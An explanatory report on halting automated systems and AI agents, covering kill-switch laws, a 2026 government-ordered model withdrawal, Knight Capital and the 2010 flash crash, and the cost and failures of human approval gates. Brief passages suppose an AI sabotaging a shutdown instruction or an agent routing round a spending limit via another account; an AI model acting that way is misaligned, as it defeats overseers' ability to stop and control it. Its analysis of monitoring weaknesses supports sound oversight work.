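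The EU AI Act requires the provider to build the stop button, under Article 14(4)(e), and leaves the deployer to decide when to suspend use, under Article 26(5). The deployer must do so once it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even if staff follow the provider's instructions, and it must then also inform the provider and the authorities. Public authorities may not press the button themselves. They can order a withdrawal or recall, but those procedures take days or weeks. The Act specifies whom each firm must notify but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

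Neither article applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even after those dates, the duties probably won't cover an ordinary invoice agent, because the Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. A firm that wants a tested stop procedure for such an agent will have to write it into its own rules and contracts.

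In the United States, no AI-specific law in the survey gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would create that power for the largest models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident such as the sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no switch of its own and would rely on the company to carry out the order. The measures would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by disabling a single capability.

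*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, and that Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill appeared.

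Two related efforts are no further along. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, and that Congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that sets up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) describes a kill switch as one option for the panel to consider, so the order does not oblige any company to build one. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to have the capability for a full shutdown and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

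### A halt that reached every customer

A government order in June 2026 is an example of such disruption. Anthropic had released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to *The Law of Stop*, Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was open only to selected security teams and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm.

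The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so it could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls the result "a de facto global shutdown". Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline cited in *The Law of Stop*. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that British users lost the technology without warning. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter against the demonstrated bypass. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

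This halt was successful in terms of speed, because one company removed a widely used model within hours. But it could not be narrow, because the order depended on a distinction that Anthropic's systems did not make. A firm whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent for more than two weeks through no fault of its own. The model's return was better designed than its withdrawal. Perez notes that the return proceeded in steps and depended on evidence that the fault was fixed, whereas most laws on stopping AI don't specify when a system may resume.

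Security specialists expect future shutdowns to cause similar trouble. In ITPro, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows could fail overnight if a model suddenly becomes unavailable, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies face the greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both work for companies that sell security products, and neither gives figures for the losses, but the June withdrawal shows that the scenario is realistic. The AI Kill Switch Act anticipates part of the problem, as it might require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

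The same problem of scope exists inside a firm. If the invoice agent and the payroll program use one shared account at the bank, withdrawing the agent's access also stops the salaries, and a clerk who knows this will hesitate to do it. Specialists interviewed by IT Brew recommend giving each agent its own identity, with permissions that staff can revoke separately and that expire after a set time. An expiry date won't stop a payment already on its way, but it will end the access of an agent everyone has forgotten. The firm will also need people who can pay urgent invoices by hand while the agent is off.

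## How did automated trading replace human interruption?

For decades, trading firms have let software act within milliseconds, and regulators have documented some of its failures second by second. A trade reaches its commit point when an exchange's computer matches a buy order with a sell order. The firm can cancel its order until then, but afterwards its only remedy is usually to trade the shares back at the current price.

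### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how one broker lost more than $460 million in a morning. Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

The fault lay in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme that began on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function named Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and nobody tested Power Peg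 afterwards.

Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag still started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. That left almost an hour and a half, enough time for somebody working at an ordinary pace to find the eighth server and disconnect it, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

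After the opening, 212 customer orders set off millions of others. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, though the actual loss depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions. At that average rate, a halt after 35 seconds, the invoice clerk's time, would have kept the loss to about $6 million.

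Knight did have controls, and several of them registered the problem.

| Control | What it did that morning | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| Error emails | 97 arrived before the opening | Nobody had the task of reading them |
| Price cap | It kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the market price | It did not cover the 212 orders, which had come in before the opening |
| Record of completed orders | Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete | This information did not reach SMARS |
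| $2 million limit on the account for unmatched trades | The account filled up with unwanted positions | Knight had not linked the limit to the program that sent orders |
| Risk screen | Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening | The screen gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged under heavy trading |
| Yearly certificate from the chief executive | It confirmed that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rules | The reviews behind it had not considered a malfunction in SMARS |

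The $2 million limit is the most instructive of these. If Knight's $6.65 billion in positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit that blocked further orders could have ended the episode at roughly that point. Instead, the limit depended on a person remembering the figure and comparing it with a delayed display. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

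Knight's attempt to repair the fault made it worse. The firm had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market, although they could have disconnected it without knowing the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This rolled those servers back to a state that included Power Peg, so they began sending surplus orders too. As the SEC concluded, the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

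Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). That equals about 70 seconds of losses at the average rate, so the penalty added little to the incentive Knight already had. Earlier, in October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly quoted prices based on test data. It responded with changes that covered only that kind of error, without a general review.

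### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 began with software that followed its user's instructions. It centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which trades at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the American futures and stock market regulators, describes how a fund started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth $4.1 billion. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

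The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. It sold the first 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same number had taken more than five hours in an earlier sale, when the fund combined manual orders with several programs, some of which took account of price and time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, first bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then, unfilled buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. A program that follows volume sells faster when volume rises, even if few new buyers have appeared.

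Donohue, chief executive of the exchange CME, told the regulators in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010) that in the final moments of the decline the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and that the last six points took five milliseconds. Stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, caused that six-point drop. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order.

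A five-millisecond fall is too fast for a person to interrupt. At 2:45:28, CME's Stop Logic, an automatic mechanism, suspended trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when pending stop orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was six points for the E-mini. The price stabilised when trading resumed and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

The five-second pause lasted a thousand times as long as the last part of the fall. Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, explains that CME matched no orders during such a pause, but traders could still enter, change and cancel them. They could not enter market orders, which accept any price. The chain of stop orders broke because no sale could trigger the next one, and buyers could place new orders. The regulators' report found that selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew. Few people could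 have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving other programs time to respond.

It is less certain how much of the recovery CME's pause caused. Duffy was CME's executive chairman, so he and Donohue were both defending their own exchange. Duffy also mentions renewed buying by several firms at the lowest price before he discusses the pause, so the recovery may have begun before the pause did. A large fund that tracks the same index had no Stop Logic of its own, yet its price began to rise at about the same time. This may only mean that traders who watch both markets spread the recovery to the fund. However, Stop Logic had already paused the E-mini several times under similar conditions during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

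Automatic pauses helped less in the stock market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could judge whether the price data were wrong, whether their losses were bearable and whether there had been a catastrophe they did not yet know about. A significant number of firms then withdrew altogether. Some traded by hand but could handle only a few securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had meant to honour, and some shares sold for a cent.

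CME had stopped all trading in one market at once and reopened it automatically, but the stock-trading firms stopped one by one, and each waited for people to decide whether to restart. An automatic halt therefore does not remove the delay of human judgement if people must decide whether to resume trading.

### The controls in order

Six months after the crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, such as those with a price or size out of range or those that duplicate an earlier order. The chief executive must certify compliance every year. The rule already applied when Knight failed, but a legal duty to have automatic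 limits stops no orders until someone builds and connects them. The SEC's case against Knight was the first it brought under the rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and limits on order value, order size and the number of messages. Firms must also have a throttle that counts how often a trading strategy has run and shuts the system off after a preset number of repetitions. Only a designated member of staff may turn it on again. If a firm wants to send an order that a limit has blocked, the risk department must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, for that trade only.

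Human monitoring is still compulsory. While a firm is sending orders, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both watch its algorithms, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert.

RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, confirmed in a 2017 answer, *Kill functionality*, that the duty covers all outstanding orders on any trading venue. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. The function does not affect completed trades, and cancelling existing orders does not by itself stop a program from sending new ones, so RTS 6 separately requires arrangements for shutting down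 the algorithm. Shutting it down would have mattered more than cancelling orders at Knight, where orders turned into trades at about 1,500 a second.

Exchanges have their own controls in case a firm's fail. EU rules reproduced in the handbook of Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, require trading venues to limit how many orders each member may send per second. Venues must also be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unexecuted orders. By 2010, CME rejected orders priced far from the market and any E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts. A cap on the size of single orders cannot stop 75,000 contracts that arrive in small orders, so it must be combined with limits on the total or on speed. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a limit on speed, which briefly suspends trading when a price moves too far within a set time. For share-index futures, one trigger suspends the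 whole group of related contracts.

A market-wide halt stops trading everywhere once an index falls far enough. In 2010 the thresholds were falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow Jones index. None of them triggered on 6 May, because the index fell slightly less than 10 per cent and only the 20 per cent threshold applied at that time of day. Since 2013 the thresholds have been falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500.

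The last control is to cancel trades after they have been executed. On 6 May more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their price at 2:40 p.m. The SEC explained that officials from the exchanges agreed on this threshold only as the markets closed, and then cancelled all such trades. If a share had stood at $40 at 2:40 p.m., a seller at $16 got it back but a seller at $17 did not, although both had lost more than half its value within 20 minutes.

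| Stage | Control | Does it act without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order leaves the firm | Limits on capital, price, size and duplicates | Yes, if the firm has linked them to its orders |
| Before the order leaves the firm | Throttle on repetitions | Yes, but a person must restart the system |
| At the exchange | Price bands and order ceilings | Yes |
| At the exchange | Stop Logic | Yes, including the restart |
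| Across exchanges | Market-wide halt | Yes, once the index reaches the threshold |
| During trading | Monitoring | The alert is automatic, the response is human |
| During trading | Kill functionality | Usually not, because a person decides to use it |
| After the trade | Cancellation | No, officials apply a rule or agree on one |

People still do much of the work, but mostly before or after the milliseconds in which trades execute. They set limits, decide on exceptions, approve restarts and sort out trades that should not have happened.

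### What the controls cost

A halt on one exchange can shift selling to others. On 6 May the NYSE slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving sharply, while other exchanges carried on. Donohue argued that orders then went to venues with fewer buyers and pushed prices down further. The regulators' preliminary report leaves the question open, because others believed the slowdowns had attracted buyers. Donohue's times only partly support his argument. Procter & Gamble and Accenture reached their lows 83 and 104 seconds after the NYSE slowed trading in them, but 3M reached its low almost five minutes before its slowdown, so the slowdown cannot have caused that fall.

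The exchanges first responded by coordinating their pauses. From June 2010, if a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, its main exchange paused it for five minutes and all other markets had to do the same. Donohue warned of a new problem, that funds and futures that follow an index would keep trading while some of the shares behind them were paused. It was also unclear how long a pause should last. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could prove too short after major news.

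Another worry is that traders who expect a halt will hurry to sell before it and so cause it, which economists call the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week. On two days, a 5 per cent fall paused trading, and within minutes of trading resuming the fall reached 7 per cent, which ended trading for the day. The two thresholds were so close that anyone who still wanted to sell had good reason to rush. In March 2020 American markets halted four times at 7 per cent but never reached the second threshold of 13 per cent. The wider gap may have helped, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

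The power to cancel trades also changed firms' behaviour during the crash. A firm that bought a collapsing share usually sold something else to offset the risk. If the exchange later cancelled the purchase but not the sale, the firm would be left with only the sale and exposed to the next price movement. Firms told regulators that they weighed this risk, among others, when deciding whether to keep trading. Uncertainty about which trades would stand therefore gave buyers a reason to stay away when they were needed. CME publishes in advance the price ranges within which it will not cancel trades, and it cancelled none that day.

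RTS 6 also requires a lot of routine work. Firms must keep a separate testing environment, employ enough staff who understand the algorithms, and test their systems once a year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The regulation does not estimate what this costs. Some useful controls are cheap. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have averted Knight's failure. The value of such a check is easier to see after a failure, because a firm that installs software every week must also pay for all the checks that find nothing.

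### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Exchanges have several advantages that a firm with an AI agent may lack.

| What trading has | The invoice agent | An agent that writes emails and edits files |
|---|---|---|
| A central operator that can stop everybody | Partly: the bank can refuse the firm's payments | No: each program has its own operator |
| Standard actions | Yes: every payment has an amount and an account | No: two emails may have nothing in common |
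| A public price that reveals trouble | No: a wrong payment can look normal | No |
| Power to cancel for both sides | Rarely, once the money has arrived | No: nobody can make a recipient forget an email |

The lack of a market price affects detection most. CME's program could detect danger by monitoring a single price that changed thousands of times a day. A firm has no similar number it can monitor to detect when its agent has paid the wrong supplier or sent a customer bad advice.

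Cancellation is also harder, because a stranger who receives a misdirected €80 has not agreed to any rules for reversing the payment, whereas exchange members agree in advance to rules under which officials may void a trade. Even the operator of a trading platform may lose in court if it reverses trades without a clear right to do so, as one did in the Singapore case Quoine v B2C2.

Controls based on counts carry over to AI agents better than controls based on prices. Many of Knight's orders would have looked unremarkable one at a time. The sign of trouble was that SMARS received 212 orders and sent out millions, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the two. A firm can compare its agent's payments with the list of approved invoices in the same way, and spending caps for agents follow a similar logic. The firm can also copy the throttle, for example by having the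 payment service shut the agent out after 20 payments to the same account within a minute. In the earlier example of 600 wrong payments at €80 each, the firm would then lose €1,600 instead of the €28,000 that went out before the clerk's halt took effect. Some suppliers send 20 genuine invoices at once, so an employee would occasionally have to let a correct batch through.

Neither check would catch a single wrong payment that matches an approved invoice, and a price collar lets through any mistaken order priced within its limits. Trading firms can tolerate this because a single order of ordinary size is rarely ruinous, whereas a single tool call by an agent may delete a whole database.

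SMARS only repeated what its code prescribed, but an agent may also look for a way round a limit, much as orders moved to other exchanges when the NYSE slowed down in 2010. A throttle at one bank would do little if the agent also had the login for an account at another.

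## What does human approval cost in delay and staff?

An approval gate holds the agent's action until a person answers, so nobody has to rush to stop it before the commit point. A clerk who could never interrupt a 100-millisecond payment can still refuse to release it. Every held action takes some of a reviewer's time and may have to wait until a reviewer is free.

### How long requests wait

Suppose a firm runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour. One call in ten needs approval, and a review takes two minutes on average.

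| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Approval requests per hour (50 × 20 × 10%) | 100 |
| μ | Requests that one reviewer completes per hour (60 ÷ 2) | 30 |
| a = λ ÷ μ | Workload, in reviewers' full time | 3.33 |
| c | Reviewers on duty | 3 to 6 |
| ρ = a ÷ c | Share of the time that reviewers are busy | Depends on c |

If 100 requests arrive each hour and three reviewers can complete only 90, the backlog grows by ten an hour. At the end of an eight-hour day, 80 requests would be waiting, and the newest would wait about 53 minutes.

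Four reviewers have some time to spare, but requests still wait because they arrive unevenly. The standard way to estimate the wait is the M/M/c model, which goes back to the engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges. The first M means that requests arrive at random and independently of each other. The second means that review times vary in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short reviews and a few long ones. The c reviewers share one queue and take requests in order. The model gives:

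chance of waiting = B ÷ (S + B)

mean wait = chance of waiting ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here S is the sum 1 + a + a²/2! + … up to a^(c−1)/(c−1)!, and B is a^c ÷ (c! × (1 − ρ)). With four reviewers, S is 16.06 and B is 30.86, so there is a 66 per cent chance that all four are busy when a new request arrives. Dividing 0.66 by the spare capacity of 20 requests an hour gives an average wait of 0.033 hours, or just under two minutes.

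| Reviewers | Busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Eventually all | Grows without limit | Eventually all |
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 1 min 58 s | 12% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 24 s | 0.5% |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 7 s | Under 0.1% |

With four reviewers, an agent gets its answer after about four minutes, including the review itself. At any moment, between six and seven of the 50 agents are on hold. For every hour a fifth reviewer works, the agents together wait about 2.6 hours less, which matters more if a customer is on the phone than if an invoice is due at the end of the month. If the agents also run at night and at weekends, keeping four reviewers on duty requires about 17 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

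Several assumptions in the queueing model make the wait shorter than it would be in practice. Invoices tend to arrive in batches, and one reply from an AI model can contain several calls, so real requests bunch together and wait longer. The reviewers in the queueing model do nothing else, whereas people who review code alongside their other work often take hours to start a review. Sharing one queue also shortens the wait. If each of the four reviewers could approve only one department's requests, at 25 an hour each, the mean wait would be ten minutes instead of two. However, if every review took exactly two minutes, the mean wait with a shared queue would roughly halve.

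The model also relies on the assumption that agents keep making requests while earlier ones wait. If each of the 50 agents stops until it has an answer, the queue can never exceed 50 requests. The agents then work more slowly, because three reviewers can handle only 90 requests an hour in total, and at least a tenth of the planned work doesn't get done.

One approval in ten calls is infrequent by the standards of 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) found that 47 per cent of deployed agents ran for fewer than five steps before a person had to intervene, and about two thirds ran for fewer than ten. The study combined answers from 306 practitioners with 20 case studies and covered 26 fields, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). If a step is roughly one tool call, most of those agents needed a person more often than the agents in the example. These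 figures don't show how much of people's time was needed, because an intervention can be much shorter or longer than a two-minute approval.

### What happens when reviewers fall behind

The reviewers in the model take two minutes per request however many are waiting, but people under pressure speed up. Three reviewers could keep pace with 100 requests an hour if they cut the average review to just under 1.8 minutes. If they cut it to one minute, the mean wait would fall to about 13 seconds, shorter than with five reviewers taking two minutes each. A firm that tracked only waiting times would mistake these hurried reviews for an improvement.

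Something similar happened at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analyses 196,212 of the company's pull requests, made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

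With the same growth, the six reviewers in the example would receive 310 requests an hour but could complete only 180. The company avoided an endless queue by reviewing less. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50 per cent. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It is unlikely that most of these extra approvals followed a careful reading, though some may have.

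AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. This figure measures elapsed time rather than reviewers' working time. If working time in the example also rose by 20 per cent, the reviews would occupy four reviewers full time, and a team of four could never clear a backlog.

The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, which is the best evidence that thinner review did no harm. He et al. treat this cautiously because many defects, outages and maintenance problems do not lead to a reversal. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not assign the tools at random. The study therefore provides stronger evidence about where reviewers' time went than about whether the code got worse.

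### Habitual consent

A pull request usually contains a whole piece of work. Agents that ask before each action produce smaller and far more frequent requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

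According to Anthropic figures reported by Flowhat (2026), users approved 93 per cent of prompts in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August, puts the share at 97 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if 97 of 100 prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them.

The blog Hyrax describes a more informative test, one with a known danger. Anthropic's testers came across a disguised dangerous command and blocked it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. An automated classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

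At 25 requests an hour, each of the four reviewers in the example would reach 50 after two hours. Their judgement may hold up for longer, because a two-minute review is more thorough than a click on a prompt. Fatigue also explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it has made the classifier the default on several of its plans.

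Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user can reject a safe one because they prefer another approach. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent can make a payment with a wrong digit in the account number. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

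Constant prompts take up the user's time even when the user answers every one correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent will soon stop to ask a question. Anthropic also reports that users of the automatic mode on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, though some of that difference may come from which developers choose to turn the mode on.

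### Lost skill and missing context

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents erode the skill of the people who oversee them. Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case that needs a person. A clerk who used to check invoices by hand knows which suppliers round their amounts and which never charge for delivery. After two years of approving an agent's checks, the clerk may have forgotten these details, and a new colleague may never learn them.

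Two known biases make this worse. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and they judge a case differently once they have seen someone else's answer. An approval request triggers both biases because it presents a finished decision and asks for consent.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk rather than a measured effect. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train the next version of the agent on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, this training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without checking.

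Even an alert and skilled reviewer may lack the information to judge a request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the failure typically took another two thirds of the run's length to become visible. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who sees only the last call sees none of that evidence, and reading the whole run would take much longer than two minutes. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so the percentages don't show how often agents go wrong.

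People can't easily gain that context by watching the agent throughout. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* found that supervision narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

### What more careful reviews cost

Mitchell and colleagues propose "strategic friction", meaning steps that deliberately slow reviewers down. Reviewers might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind, or choose from several options instead of accepting or rejecting one.

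All of this takes time, as do the planted errors and enforced breaks on the same list of remedies, and queueing multiplies the delay. The table applies the M/M/c model to the example, with illustrative durations.

| Change | Mean wait, four reviewers | Mean wait, five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 min | 24 s |
| Five planted errors an hour | 3 min | 30 s |
| 15 more seconds per review | 7.8 min | 50 s |
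| 30 more seconds per review | Grows without limit | 1.9 min |
| A ten-minute break every hour, in turns | Grows without limit | Just under 2 min |

Spending fifteen more seconds on each request adds only an eighth to the work but almost quadruples the wait, because the four reviewers were already busy 83 per cent of the time. With five reviewers, the same fifteen seconds adds less than half a minute to each request's wait. A firm that wants careful reviews must therefore pay for reviewers who are idle about a third of the time, and it will be tempted to see them as surplus.

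Reviewers also need time to maintain their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Doing this for half a day a week would take a tenth of each reviewer's time, and four reviewers would then be busy for 93 per cent of their remaining time.

A firm can look for signs of fatigue in its own records, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever a firm measures. A reviewer who knows the firm times reviews can leave the window open longer. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike tools that make them think harder, even when the tools reduce their overreliance on AI.

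### Reviewing fewer requests

Firms can instead send people fewer requests. If only 5 per cent of calls needed approval, the mean wait with three reviewers would be 27 seconds, about the same as with five reviewers at 10 per cent. But choosing which requests to leave out is difficult.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested one way to choose. They gave 16 AI systems 750 cases from clinical auditing. Each system searched a patient's record to answer a question, for example whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and then stated how confident it was. A person would review every case in which the confidence fell below a threshold. The combined reliability is:

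reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The researchers set each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above a target of 76 per cent. They then checked on the other half whether the result met the target with 95 per cent confidence. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review.

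| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |
| Errors among cases that nobody reviews (arithmetic) | 22% | 16% |

In 1,000 cases, reviewers would need to check 392 of GPT-5.4's answers and 296 of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones, so reviewers would spend less time on answers that were already correct.

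No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of them right, which matters given the evidence on habitual consent. If fatigue pushed reviewers' accuracy below 80.5 per cent, the GPT-5.4 arrangement would no longer meet the target. The amount of review a system needs also depends on how finely it grades its confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9 per cent of cases and MiniMax only 33.9 per cent. None of Qwen's available thresholds came close to the target, so it had to overshoot. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five levels of confidence and met the target only when people reviewed every case.

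Selective review of this kind misses confident mistakes. Even with Sonnet 5, the system was wrong in about one in six of the cases that no person would see. A target of 76 per cent would also be far too low for payments, and higher targets quickly remove the savings. At 85 per cent, every system needed a person for more than 90 per cent of cases. Confidence does not measure the stakes, so a single threshold treats an €80 payment and a €48,000 payment alike. Chatrath and colleagues allow firms to add a separate limit on the risk of severe losses, but the clinical test did not use one.

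A program can check requests without relying on the agent's own confidence, for example by comparing each account number with the supplier's file and passing on only the mismatches. If such checks settled 80 of the 100 requests an hour, two reviewers could handle the rest with a mean wait of 15 seconds. The remaining requests would probably be the difficult ones, though, and if each took four minutes, the mean wait would exceed three minutes. Fixed rules would also still let through the invoice for advice the supplier never gave. A classifier can catch some cases that no rule covers, but Anthropic's missed 11 per cent of the disguised commands in the test. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* notes that it can also block safe actions. A person then has to review those actions.

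Sampling reduces reviewers' workload most predictably, because the firm decides how many actions they check, but the rest go ahead without review. If reviewers check a random tenth of payments, a single wrong payment has a 90 per cent chance of going unchecked. A repeated error is easier to find. After 22 wrong payments, there is a 90 per cent chance that reviewers have checked at least one, though they must still recognise the error.

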